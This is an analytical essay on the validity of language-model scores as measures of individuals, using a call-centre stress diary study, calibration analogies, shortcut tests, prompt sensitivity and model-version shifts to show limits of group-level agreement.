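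The psychologist Peter Molenaar borrowed the term "ergodic" from thermodynamics to describe a process for which studying many people once gives the same results as studying one person many times. In *Ergodicity in psychology*, Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain that ergodicity requires a process to be stationary, meaning that its averages, spread and correlations don't change over time, and homogeneous, meaning that they are the same for everyone. In *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell (2009) concluded that group results apply to individuals only when such conditions hold, which is rare.

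A model's good fit to a group is not evidence that the model holds for each person in it. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which Molenaar and co-workers gave artificial people different underlying structures, so that one person's answers depended on one latent state, another's on two, and so on. A model with only one or two latent states still fitted the group's data very well.

Daily stress among the call-centre workers fails both conditions. Their average rating was 3.8 on the first day and 3.0 over the whole study, and some workers had much higher averages than others. The group results can still be useful. Adolf and Fried (2019) replied to the stricter view in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, pointing out that group results can apply to individuals once researchers have accounted for the ways in which people differ.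 If workers differed only in their usual level of stress, for example, subtracting each worker's average would remove the difference. *Statistics is not measurement* (2025) claims that differences between people are uninformative about changes within them, which seems too strong. If most workers' stress rises with their scores, a reasonable first guess is that the next worker's does too.

A correlation found across a group is a better guess about one person when people vary less. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared correlations across people with correlations within each person in six sets of repeated measurements. In one set, 78 people rated their fear and their avoidance of activities four times a day for a month. The correlation averaged 0.46 across people and 0.23 within them, and the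 individual correlations had a standard deviation of 0.23. If the individual correlations follow a bell curve, about one person in six has a negative correlation, meaning that they avoid activities less when they are more afraid.

With about 130 ratings per person, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.08, so most of this variation is probably real. The gap between 0.46 and 0.23 is harder to interpret. More than half of the 78 people had an anxiety disorder or depression, and the rest were healthy. Mixing the two groups probably raised the correlation across people, because the patients would have been more fearful and more avoidant.

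### The daily stress study

Jeong and colleagues could separate the two levels because their 279 workers kept diaries for up to 15 days, which gave 3,556 person-days. A person-day is everything one worker recorded in one day. The researchers split each of GPT-5.2's thirteen daily scores into the worker's average and that day's difference from it, then estimated how each part related to the day's stress rating. The table shows eight of the thirteen results, in points of stress per standard deviation of the score, with 95% intervals.

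| Score | Changes within a worker | Differences between workers |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 0.68 (0.60 to 0.77) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.72) |
| Work-related content | 0.47 (0.38 to 0.55) | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.47) |
| Time pressure | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.53) | 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63) |
| Positive emotion | −0.43 (−0.51 to −0.36) | −0.24 (−0.40 to −0.07) |
| Anxiety | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.38) | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.54) |
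| References to other people | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.30) | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.25) |
| Self-focus | 0.11 (0.04 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.03 to 0.25) |
| Coping | −0.06 (−0.11 to 0.00) | 0.04 (−0.13 to 0.22) |

Twelve scores, all except coping, tracked changes in stress within workers. Three of the twelve (self-focus, references to other people and physical complaints) had no significant relation to differences in stress between workers. Jeong and colleagues conclude that results at the two levels differ, so a score that ranks people does not necessarily track change in one person.

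The warning is sound, but these results only weakly support it. The two estimates for self-focus are identical, and the one between workers is less certain only because it rests on 279 averages rather than 3,556 days. The columns also use different units, since a standard deviation of workers' averages covers a different number of points on the scoring scale than a standard deviation of daily changes. The researchers also adjusted for depression and personality, measured once per worker at the start. That adjustment could shrink the estimates between workers but would hardly affect those within workers.

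None of the scores came close to the reversal in the invented example. *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* (2026) also found that features of students' speech followed changes in each student's stress. But the slope of 0.68 for negative emotion is an average across all 279 workers, whose individual slopes may have been quite different.

### What the scores are worth for one worker

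Jeong and colleagues also used the scores to predict the stress ratings of workers they had left out when fitting the model. They compared predictions from background information alone (such as age, sex, depressive symptoms, personality and the number of words spoken) with predictions that added scores from LIWC, the word-counting program, or from GPT-5.2. The last column gives 1.96 times the typical error, a rough 95% interval.

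| Information used | Variance explained | Typical error | Rough interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 13.2% | 2.03 points | ±4.0 |
| Background and LIWC | 16.9% | 1.98 points | ±3.9 |
| Background and GPT-5.2 | 30.4% | 1.82 points | ±3.6 |
| All three | 31.3% | 1.80 points | ±3.5 |

With GPT-5.2's scores, the explained variance more than doubled, but the interval became only a tenth narrower. This is because variance is in squared points. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings, about 2.18 here, and *R*² is the share of variance explained, then

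$$\text{typical error} = \sigma\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

A model would have to explain 75% of the variance to halve the error of predictions made without any information about the worker. For its predictions to fall within one point either way, it would have to explain nearly 95%.

If the predicted stress is 5, the interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6, so the worker could be having a calm day or a very bad one. This calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, which conformal intervals would not require. Predictions of a group's average can be much more accurate. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the predicted average for 400 workers would be off by less than 0.2 points 95% of the time.

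The interval of ±3.6 applies to a new worker whose usual stress is unknown. If a company had two weeks of a worker's ratings, it could use their average as its prediction. The standard deviation was 1.4 for the workers' averages and 2.18 overall. An estimate based on these figures is that such a prediction would typically be off by about 1.8 points. This method requires no language model and is as accurate as combining the thirteen scores with the background information.

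The scores would be more useful as an addition to the worker's own history. If the slope of 0.68 is the same for every worker, a rough calculation suggests that when a worker's negative-emotion score is one standard deviation above its usual level, the stress rating will be above its usual level about two times in three. At two standard deviations, it would be about four times in five. A manager who took every raised score as a sign of a stressful day would therefore often be wrong.

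Running GPT-5.2 again on the same transcript changes the score much less. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, repeatability is 0.942 for a single run, which is what the diary analysis used, and 0.987 for the average of five runs, which is the study's headline figure. The standard error of 0.016 puts a score of 0.6 between 0.57 and 0.63. Even if that error also describes an average of five runs, the error of one run would be only √5 times larger, or about 0.036.

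The interval from repeated runs therefore covers about 6% of the scoring scale, while the interval for the worker's stress covers about 71% of the stress scale. The comparison is loose because the two scales measure different things, but someone who saw only "0.6, plus or minus 0.03" would greatly overestimate how much they could infer about the worker from the score.

Some of the error of 1.82 points comes from the self-ratings. A worker asked twice about the same afternoon might answer 4 and then 5. If random slips like this had a standard deviation of one point, the predictions would miss the worker's underlying stress by about 1.5 points, and the interval would be ±3.0. But someone who always plays down their stress makes the same error every time, and these data can't be used to correct it.

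### Talking about stress and then rating it

The workers rated their stress right after describing it aloud. A worker might say that the morning was terrible and a moment later enter an 8. GPT-5.2 is then partly converting a spoken self-report into a number, which the study compares with the number the same person typed. This ability is useful, but it differs from detecting stress in ordinary speech. Describing a bad morning may also have changed the rating, as telling their stories may have done for the veterans.

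Findings on less directed language are mixed. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (2025) found that language measures were related to self-reported emotion in a two-minute monologue but not significantly in a 30-minute conversation. People may reveal less when nobody has asked them to talk about a topic, or, as the paper suggests, one rating may poorly summarise half an hour of changing feelings. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) used notes that students wrote about their concerns without being asked about health. Language features added between 0.05 and 3.7 percentage points to the variance explained, but half of the notes were three words or shorter, which left little to analyse.

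Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) used a more neutral prompt in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*. They asked 108 adults to talk for about a minute each day about the day's most significant event, including how they behaved and felt. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological problem, such as negative affectivity (a tendency towards distress) and disinhibition. The participants also filled in an 81-item questionnaire at the end of each day. The models' average scores correlated with the matching questionnaire scores at 0.42 between people and 0.28 within people.

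Negative affectivity had the highest correlations, at 0.61 between people and 0.43 within them. A correlation of 0.43 narrows the interval for a person's daily change by only about a tenth, similar to the gain in the call-centre study. The average correlation of 0.28 narrows it by 4%. These scores therefore measured differences in distress between people better than changes in one person's distress from day to day.

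Ringwald and colleagues also tested discriminant validity, which Jeong and colleagues acknowledge they did not establish. At both levels, each of the five scores correlated more strongly with its questionnaire counterpart than with the other four. The pattern was less clear when they compared average scores with a separate questionnaire from the start of the study, though the daily self-reports had the same problem. In the call-centre study, however, stress within individual workers was more closely related to how much they talked about work than to how anxious the model judged them to be, and almost every score rose or fell with stress. A negative-emotion score might therefore correlate about equally well with stress, tiredness or annoyance at a long shift.

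### What the experts judged

Jeong and colleagues had a psychiatrist and two clinical psychologists compare GPT-5.2's scores with LIWC's without knowing which were which. The experts preferred GPT-5.2's in 261 of 312 decisions, or 83.7%. The researchers chose the 104 transcripts on which the two methods disagreed most, so they caution against applying the figure to transcripts in general. LIWC was also at a disadvantage because it had no usable Korean dictionary and scored machine translations into English instead.

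The experts may also have been able to guess which scores came from LIWC. It scored sadness as zero on 86% of days, compared with 44% for GPT-5.2, so a profile full of zeros was a clue. The three experts' initials suggest that they co-wrote the paper. Their preference for one set of scores also doesn't show that those scores were accurate about the worker.

The researchers had used GPT-5.2's scores and the background information to predict which workers would score at least 19 on the Perceived Stress Scale, a ten-item questionnaire, after the diary period. The predictions were wrong for 42 workers. The same experts then read each of these workers' transcripts and daily ratings and attributed the error to the questionnaire, the data or the model. They could choose more than one.

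| Type of error | Workers | Most common attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted high stress, questionnaire below 19 | 17 | The questionnaire (53% of attributions) |
| Predicted lower stress, questionnaire 19 or above | 25 | The model (50% of attributions) |

Across both types, 39% of the attributions were to the model, 33% to the questionnaire and 28% to the data. The experts mentioned the model's failure to detect defensive cheerfulness as one of its faults. Jeong and colleagues conclude that checking scores against a questionnaire may overstate a model's failures.

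That is plausible, especially near the cut-off, since a worker who scores 18 is hardly different from one who scores 19. But the experts knew both the prediction and the questionnaire result, and they reviewed only the errors. If they had also reviewed workers for whom the two agreed, they might have found fault with the questionnaire there too, which would have turned some of the model's successes into mistakes. The researchers also could not check the 165 workers they excluded because the final questionnaire was missing. If stressed workers were more likely to drop out, the results may not apply to them, although they are the people for whom the results matter most.

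### The same score for different people

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether the relation between a score and stress depended on depressive symptoms or on any of five personality traits. They ran 156 tests, one for each combination of thirteen scores, two levels and six characteristics. Four results remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

Only one of the four concerned changes within a worker. When workers with at least moderate depressive symptoms talked more about work than usual, their stress rose by 0.37 points more per standard deviation than other workers' did. About a quarter of the workers had such symptoms and the overall slope was 0.47, so the slopes were roughly 0.75 for them and 0.38 for the rest. The same increase in talk about work would then suggest about twice as large a rise in stress for a worker with such symptoms as for one without.

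The other three results concerned differences between workers. Stress was more strongly related to average positive and negative emotion among workers with depressive symptoms, and to average talk about work among extraverts.

Four of the 156 tests showed a difference between slopes. The other 152 are only weak evidence that the scores mean much the same for nearly everyone, because detecting such a difference takes a lot of data and only 68 workers had depressive symptoms. The tests also left out age and sex, either of which could affect how openly people complain.

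A steeper slope doesn't prove that the score means something different, either. Work may be more stressful for people who are depressed. The score for work-related content could then be equally accurate for everyone, and only the effect of work on stress would vary. To find out, researchers would need to test measurement invariance, which holds if people in the same state get the same expected score whatever group they belong to. In *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014) treat this as separate from the question of whether patterns within people match those between them. Ringwald and colleagues say they could not test for bias across demographic and cultural groups in their sample.

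### Evidence about one person

To see what would give one worker's score a clear meaning, let *C* be the stress of worker *i* on day *t* and *S* the model's score:

$$S_{it} = a_i + b_i C_{it} + e_{it}$$

Here *a* is how negative the worker sounds when not stressed at all, *b* is how much the score rises with each point of stress, and *e* is everything else that affects the score. If *a* and *b* were the same for everyone, a manager could compare any two workers' scores. If only *a* differed, the manager could compare a worker's score with that worker's earlier scores but not with a colleague's. If *b* differed too, a rise of 0.1 would mean a large change in stress for one worker and a small one for another. Finding emotion representations inside the model would not reveal a worker's *a* or *b*, because these also depend on how the worker talks.

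Estimating the correlation between one worker's score and stress takes many measurements of that worker. If the true correlation is 0.4, thirteen days of data give a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the correlation could be positive or negative. With 85 days, the interval is about 0.2 to 0.57. Studies of nearly this length are feasible. *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives of Adolescents* (Hadar Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compares models fitted to the whole group with models fitted to individuals, using 7,680 texts from 97 teenagers, about 79 each. A company with less data could start from the group's slope and adjust it towards the worker's own as more data arrive.

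A manager following one worker also needs to know how reliably the score detects changes from one day to the next, which repeated runs on the same transcript can't show. Diary researchers sometimes report a measure's reliability for such changes separately from its reliability for differences between people. For a six-item questionnaire on negative mood, *Evaluating general parent-adolescent relations as a context for daily relationship processes* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.90 for differences between teenagers and 0.81 for changes within them.

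An average error can also be misleading when errors are larger at some score levels than at others. Suppose the typical error in predicted stress were 1.6 points on the 85% of days with low or moderate negative-emotion scores and 2.75 points on the 15% with high ones. The overall figure would still be 1.82, but the interval would be ±3.1 on most days and ±5.4 on the high-scoring days, when a manager would want to act. Researchers should therefore report how stress varied among days with scores near 0.6 and among days at other score levels.

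Researchers would have to repeat this validation for every model. In Jeong and colleagues' study, workers' average scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 correlated at 0.94, but one model's scores were systematically higher, so a 0.6 from one would not mean the same as a 0.6 from the other.

Researchers could take days on which older and younger workers gave the same stress rating and check whether the scores also match. If scores on days rated 6 averaged 0.4 for older workers and 0.6 for younger ones, a single cut-off would miss more stress among the older workers. The difference may instead come from the ratings, because older workers might use the stress scale differently. A second indicator that doesn't depend on how people describe themselves, such as sleep or sick leave, would help show whether the scores or the ratings were the cause.

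## Whether tests from outside can replace knowledge of the inside

People who calibrate physical instruments also have to decide how much they need to know about how the instrument works inside. The philosopher Eran Tal distinguishes two approaches. In black-box calibration, one compares the instrument's readings with standards of known value and finds a rule for converting readings into values. In white-box calibration, one also models the instrument's parts and how each affects the reading. *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement* (Venner, 2022) describes Tal's white-box model as a measurement process divided into modules.

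Anyone can calibrate a mercury thermometer as a black box, without knowing why mercury rises. They mark the height of the mercury in melting ice and again in the steam above boiling water, then divide the distance between the marks into 100 equal steps. A white-box model would include how much the mercury and the glass expand, and how much of the mercury is as hot as the liquid being measured.

Suppose the maker calibrated the thermometer with the whole column of mercury immersed, but a chemist dips in only the bulb. The exposed mercury is cooler and takes up less room, so the reading is too low. For each degree of warming, mercury expands by about 0.00016 of its volume more than the glass around it. If *n* degrees of the column are exposed,

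$$\text{error} \approx 0.00016 \times n \times (T_{\text{liquid}} - T_{\text{exposed}})$$

With 80 degrees of the column exposed at 25 °C and the liquid at 100 °C, the thermometer reads almost 1 °C too low. The original calibration does not reveal this error. Someone could discover it without any theory by testing the thermometer partly immersed, but they would have to think of running that test.

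In *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (2001), Phillips, Estler and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology explain that a calibration holds only under stated conditions. For example, checking a micrometer on flat blocks doesn't calibrate it for measuring balls, because the blocks don't show whether its jaws are flat and parallel. Outside the stated conditions, the user needs further evidence, such as a mathematical model of the measurement or the manufacturer's specifications. A laboratory can also test a voltmeter at many room temperatures from the start. Tests from outside can therefore replace a model of the inside, but only for the conditions tested.

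### Standards and stable conditions

Pure ice melts at the same temperature everywhere at normal pressure, so people can use it to check a thermometer. No diary entry has a known distress level that could be used to check a language model's score in the same way. The available substitutes are readers' ratings of transcripts and workers' ratings of their own stress, and both contain errors.

Tal (2017) argues in *Calibration* that standards are useful but not strictly necessary, because calibration consists of building models of the measurement process and testing how well they predict and fit together. This approach helps little with stress scores until someone has a good model of how a worker's mood affects the score. Grain calibration, which splits one judgement into several and states a rule for combining them, supplies only part of such a model.

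The conditions are a bigger problem. Engineers can list most of what affects a thermometer, but a text can differ from the tested ones in topic, length, dialect, irony and countless other ways. The model itself can be very stable if a company runs the same file on its own computers with the same prompt and settings. A company that uses a model over the internet depends on the provider to leave it unchanged.

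Some uses don't need a standard. A June 2023 article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine gives the example of a heating system set to keep the current temperature, whatever it is, which needs only a stable sensor. Similarly, a call centre could use uncalibrated scores to check whether its diaries sound more negative this month than last, as long as the model, the prompt and the kind of diary stay the same. The article makes the same point about a teacher's grades, which can be comparable within one test but not with another teacher's grades.

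### When agreement stops at the last tested text

Jalloh's *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement* (2024) discusses what happens when scientists calibrate a new instrument against an older one with a smaller range. Agreement in the shared range doesn't rule out an error that appears only beyond it. For example, two thermometers that agree at room temperature may disagree in a furnace. Researchers also have to assume from the start that both instruments measure the same quantity, which Tal calls the common quantity assumption.

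Jalloh points out that physicists can partly check that assumption because physical quantities have dimensions. A result with the dimensions of a force cannot be a temperature. LLM scores have no dimensions, so this check cannot detect when a score for distress has been confused with a score for complaining.

Testing a random sample can put an upper limit on how often a model and human readers disagree, but only for texts like the tested ones. If a model and a panel of readers agree on 300 diaries chosen at random from a collection, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 1% of the collection. If they disagreed on 1%, the chance of finding no disagreements in the sample would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

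### A two-by-two test for distress

Researchers can write texts that separate the construct from a suspected shortcut, which is better than waiting for unusual diaries. To test whether a model responds to distress or just to complaint words, they need four versions of each text: distress with and without complaint words, and no distress with and without them.

| | With complaint words | Without complaint words |
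|---|---|---|
| Distressed | The coffee was awful and the headset was rubbish. I sat in the car for an hour because I could not make myself go in. | The coffee was fresh and the headset was new. I sat in the car for an hour because I could not make myself go in. |
| Not distressed | The coffee was awful and the headset was rubbish. I sat in the car for a minute because I wanted to hear the song end. | The coffee was fresh and the headset was new. I sat in the car for a minute because I wanted to hear the song end. |

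Each version has 25 words. The versions in a row describe the same state with different amounts of complaint, and those in a column contain the same complaints but describe different states. If *D* stands for distressed, *F* for feeling fine, *C* for complaint words and *N* for none, the two effects on the score *S* are

$$\text{effect of state} = \frac{(S_{DC}+S_{DN})-(S_{FC}+S_{FN})}{2}$$

$$\text{effect of wording} = \frac{(S_{DC}+S_{FC})-(S_{DN}+S_{FN})}{2}$$

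The next table shows what four hypothetical scorers would return.

| What the scorer responds to | Distressed, complains | Distressed, doesn't complain | Fine, complains | Fine, doesn't complain | Effect of state | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Complaint words | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Either, equally | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
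| Only both together | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All four scorers agree on distressed workers who complain and contented workers who don't, so they can be told apart only on distressed workers who don't complain and contented workers who do. The separate scores are also worth checking, because the bottom two scorers have the same average effects. For a distressed worker who doesn't complain, one of them returns a middling 0.5 and the other misses the distress completely.

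One set of four texts is not enough, because any single sentence may have its own oddities. If the effect of wording varied between sets with a standard deviation of 0.2, fifty sets would be enough to estimate the average effect to within about 0.06.

### Keeping everything else the same

The hard part is changing the state without changing anything else that could affect the score. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a collection of short scenes for studying how models represent emotion, uses no emotion words. In one scene, a man discovers his brother's signature on the forms that emptied his daughter's college fund. Each emotional scene has a neutral version with the same characters, setting and sentence structure and about the same length.

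The neutral versions in *AIPsy-Affect* remove the theft, threat or loss along with the emotion, so a model could distinguish them from the emotional versions by rating how bad the events are. Such a model would overrate the distress of a worker who takes a bad day calmly. *AIPsy-Affect* therefore goes too far in claiming that anything inside a model that distinguishes the two versions must in principle be responding to the emotion.

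Researchers can at least check the features they know how to count. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how models respond to distressed users with and without delusions, compared 14,400 simulated user messages for word categories, mental-health terms, length and punctuation. If the distressed versions in a two-by-two test contained more negations, for example, researchers could rewrite them before running the test.

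Tests that change the wording but keep the state the same can be hard to interpret. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' ratings of depression severity for the same content in English and Chinese. A good score should stay the same even under such a drastic change of wording. But the instructions changed language along with the text, so a difference in the ratings could come from either. Pairing English instructions with Chinese texts, and Chinese instructions with English texts, would separate the two effects.

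Researchers can use a model's written reasons to choose which shortcut to test, even if those reasons don't reveal how the model reached the score. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), models' reasoning about online posts centred on loaded phrases such as "lost all hope" and gave less weight to whether the writer was coping or unable to function. Replacing the loaded phrase with a plainer one, while leaving the description of daily life unchanged, would show whether the phrase affects the rating.

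Errors in ordinary data can also suggest a shortcut. In the baseball surveys behind *The signal is the ceiling*, 86% of the large errors were predictions that were too low, concentrated among fans who mentioned things like queues and parking but rated the day highly. This pattern suggests that the model was counting complaints, but the fans may also have left out what they enjoyed, in which case even a perfect reader would make the same errors. A two-by-two test could distinguish these explanations because the researchers would decide what the text contains.

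Such a test cannot rule out a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Testing every combination of the state and just five shortcuts, each present or absent, takes 2⁶, or 64, versions of each text. The test also covers only the distress that a text describes, not how the worker feels.

### Features that should not affect a score

Test developers call a feature construct-irrelevant if it affects scores without being part of what the test is meant to measure. They were looking for such features long before LLMs, because students had reason to exploit them for higher scores. Repeating text was one crude way to do this with older scoring software.

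In a chapter of *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments*, a 2017 book edited by Ercikan and Pellegrino, Isaac Bejar describes an attempt to trick e-rater, an essay-scoring program. According to its documentation, e-rater used the length and rarity of words in its scoring. Bejar's team took essays from a graduate admissions test and replaced 5% of the words with longer, rarer ones. Most scores did not rise. Weak essays had a 10–15% chance of gaining at least one point out of six, but for stronger essays the chance of losing a point reached almost 30%.

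The researchers knew which features e-rater used, so they knew what to try, and testing from outside showed how much difference it made. Nobody can list the features an LLM uses, so testers have to guess, although steering a model's internal representations may suggest candidates.

Walsh and Ivan tested a range of guesses in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, the study in which spelling mistakes had little effect. The system they examined scores skills such as collaboration from students' answers to questions about situations at work or university. GPT-5 models identify relevant features of an answer, and a regression combines them into a score from 1 to 5. They altered 545 answers in various ways and had the system rescore them.

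| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Retelling of the situation added | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful and non-judgemental | 3.28 |
| Rewritten in very simple language | 2.89 |
| Rewritten in complex language | 3.22 |
| Same answer, different question about the same skill | 2.38 |
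| Same answer, question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Retelling the situation made the answers 77% longer without raising the average score, so the system does not simply reward length. The last two rows are the most convincing because only the question changed. A system that responded just to fluent or positive language would have given the unchanged answers the same scores as before.

Walsh and Ivan conclude that the sophistication of the writing has little effect on the system's scores. Yet the complex versions scored 0.33 points higher than the very simple ones, which is more than a quarter of the scores' standard deviation. The explanation may be harmless, since GPT-5 mini rewrote the answers and could have dropped some content when it simplified them. Individual scores could also have changed in ways the averages don't show.

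Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one system. That system has separate feature and regression steps, which make it less of a black box than a model that reads an answer and returns a single number. The results are good evidence about this system, and the researchers' tests are well worth repeating on others.

### When the prompt changes

The instructions are part of the instrument, but some changes to them matter much more than others. *The signal is the ceiling* cites a 2025 study by Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, who tried a hundred wordings of the same rating task. The wordings ranged from a 32-word telegram to 563 words of Shakespearean prose, and changing them had very little effect on how the ratings correlated with other measurements. Some wordings may still have produced higher scores than others, because adding the same amount to every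 rating doesn't change a correlation.

The baseball researchers changed the decision procedure instead. Their new prompt told the model to look first for an explicit verdict, then weigh good points against bad without overemphasizing isolated complaints. With GPT-4.1, the share of predictions within one point of the fan's rating rose from 67% to 69%. The new prompt also asked for an explanation of the score, which may account for some of this small gain. With the same prompt, the share was about 67% for GPT-5.2 and about 61% for GPT-4.1-mini.

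Much larger effects appear in studies of moral "authority" that Pita summarises. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each moral concern, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had coded as authority. When other researchers showed it all the concerns at once and asked which applied, it coded far too many comments as authority, and only 13–19% of those were correct. On another collection of texts, a model assigned authority 96% more often than people did when it had no worked examples, and 38% less often than people did when it had them.

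Pita infers that an instrument whose error changes direction with the wording isn't measuring the construct. The comparison with and without examples is the better evidence, because it used the same texts. But worked examples give the model more information about which texts to count, so one would expect them to change the count. Results for care stayed stable under similar changes. People also agree more about care than about authority (the best annotator's F1 scores were 0.87 and 0.67), so the model may be most sensitive to the prompt where the construct is vague. Even so, a researcher who had used only one of these prompts would have had no sign that the count depended so heavily on it.

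*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides a more systematic check. Twelve models scored school essays in English and practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of them also scored some of the essays with a paraphrased rubric. When those eleven were ranked from most lenient to harshest, the paraphrase reversed the order of about 3 of the 55 possible pairs for the Portuguese essays and about 12 for the English essays. The effect of rewording a rubric in one language therefore does not reliably predict its effect in another.

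### What agreement between models adds

When several models give a text the same score, their agreement may not be independent evidence that the score is right. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had GPT, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qianwen score 996 short answers to science questions. The models' scores correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.91, but with the official right-or-wrong labels at only 0.56 to 0.63.

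Most of that gap probably arises because the labels are yes-or-no, as with the speed dates. Here the highest possible correlation with the labels is about 0.73, and adjusting for this limit raises the models' correlations to between about 0.76 and 0.85. Even after this adjustment, the models agreed with one another somewhat more than with the labels.

Averaging their scores provides a better test of whether the models make the same errors. Suppose each of *m* models has errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two models correlate at *ρ*. The error variance of the average is

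$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

Averaging three models' scores cuts the error variance to a third if their errors are unrelated. If the errors correlate at 0.8, 87% of the variance remains, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 80%. In Zhao and Li's data, the average of the three models separated right answers from wrong ones no better than GPT did alone (AUROC 0.903 versus 0.909). This suggests that the models share many of their errors, although Qianwen was less accurate than the others and would have pulled the average down a little. Some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the official labels.

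Models from different companies may well make the same errors, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. In this study, the models also received the same reference answers and scoring criteria. If people who write confidently online are usually right about science, several models could learn to overrate confident answers.

A measurement that works on a different principle would be a better check than a fourth language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of checking a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer. For the science answers, the equivalent would be a practical task that requires the same knowledge but no written explanation.

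Models can also rank texts about equally well and still give very different scores. Sunkavalli found that all twelve models' scores for the Brazilian essays had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. But on the exam's 0–1,000 scale, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. On the English essays, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

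Two models may disagree in this way because they apply different ideas of what a 600-point essay is, even if neither has misread the essays. Phillips and colleagues describe a similar problem among engineers who measure the diameter of a slightly irregular hole with different tools. One tool measures between two points and another finds the largest cylinder that fits, so the results differ however accurate the tools are. When models disagree for this reason, the remedy is to define the scale more exactly, with human-scored examples.

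### An updated model is a new instrument

When a provider replaces a model with a newer version, the old calibration may no longer apply. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same 977 Brazilian essays.

| Change of model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
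| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

The correlation never fell, so a school that checked only correlations would have approved every one of these changes. After the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, it would have seen its students' average drop by 133 points even though their writing was the same. A measure of agreement that accounts for the level of the scores changed noticeably in four of the five cases. All the models ran on Amazon's platform, so some of the shifts could come from changes in how Amazon ran them.

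The school can detect a shift with little work by keeping a fixed set of essays, having both versions score them, and comparing the average difference with its standard error. If the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error with 20 essays is about 11 points, so a shift of 45 points would stand out clearly but one of 19 points might not. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points. Sunkavalli similarly found that 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest needed about 100.

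Correcting the new scores takes more work. Subtracting each version's average error, measured against human scores for 100 essays, removed almost all of the 133-point drop. Across all the models, though, this kind of correction reduced the typical error of individual scores only from 191 to 160 points. Subtracting the same amount from every score is also appropriate only if a model is equally harsh on weak and strong essays. On two of the four sets of English essays, all eleven models were harsher on the better essays, and on another set the pattern was mostly reversed.

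Correcting the average also doesn't show whether the new version responds to the same features as the old one, so a call centre that had used a two-by-two test to rule out complaint counting would need to run the test again.

It should also save the old model's scores for a fixed set of texts before losing access to that model. In Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

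## How much must be known before a score is used to decide about someone

Suppose a model rates the coherence of application letters from 0 to 1, and a public employment office refuses Maria a place on a funded training course because her letter scored 0.4. The office can show that the model's scores agree closely with those of trained readers. On one view, this agreement is enough to justify using the score, even if nobody knows how the model produced it. Another view is that the office owes Maria a reason for the decision, and that the model usually being right doesn't count as one.

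### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for putting accuracy ahead of explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Many convincing medical explanations have also turned out to be wrong. London argued that if hospitals insisted on systems they could explain, they might choose less accurate ones, which would harm patients. He wanted developers to validate each system for a specific task, and hospitals to use it only for that task.

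Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe models trained on hospital records that predicted pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records, because doctors had sent the asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Testing the models on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records would have contained the same pattern. Researchers noticed the problem because one of the models was a list of readable rules.

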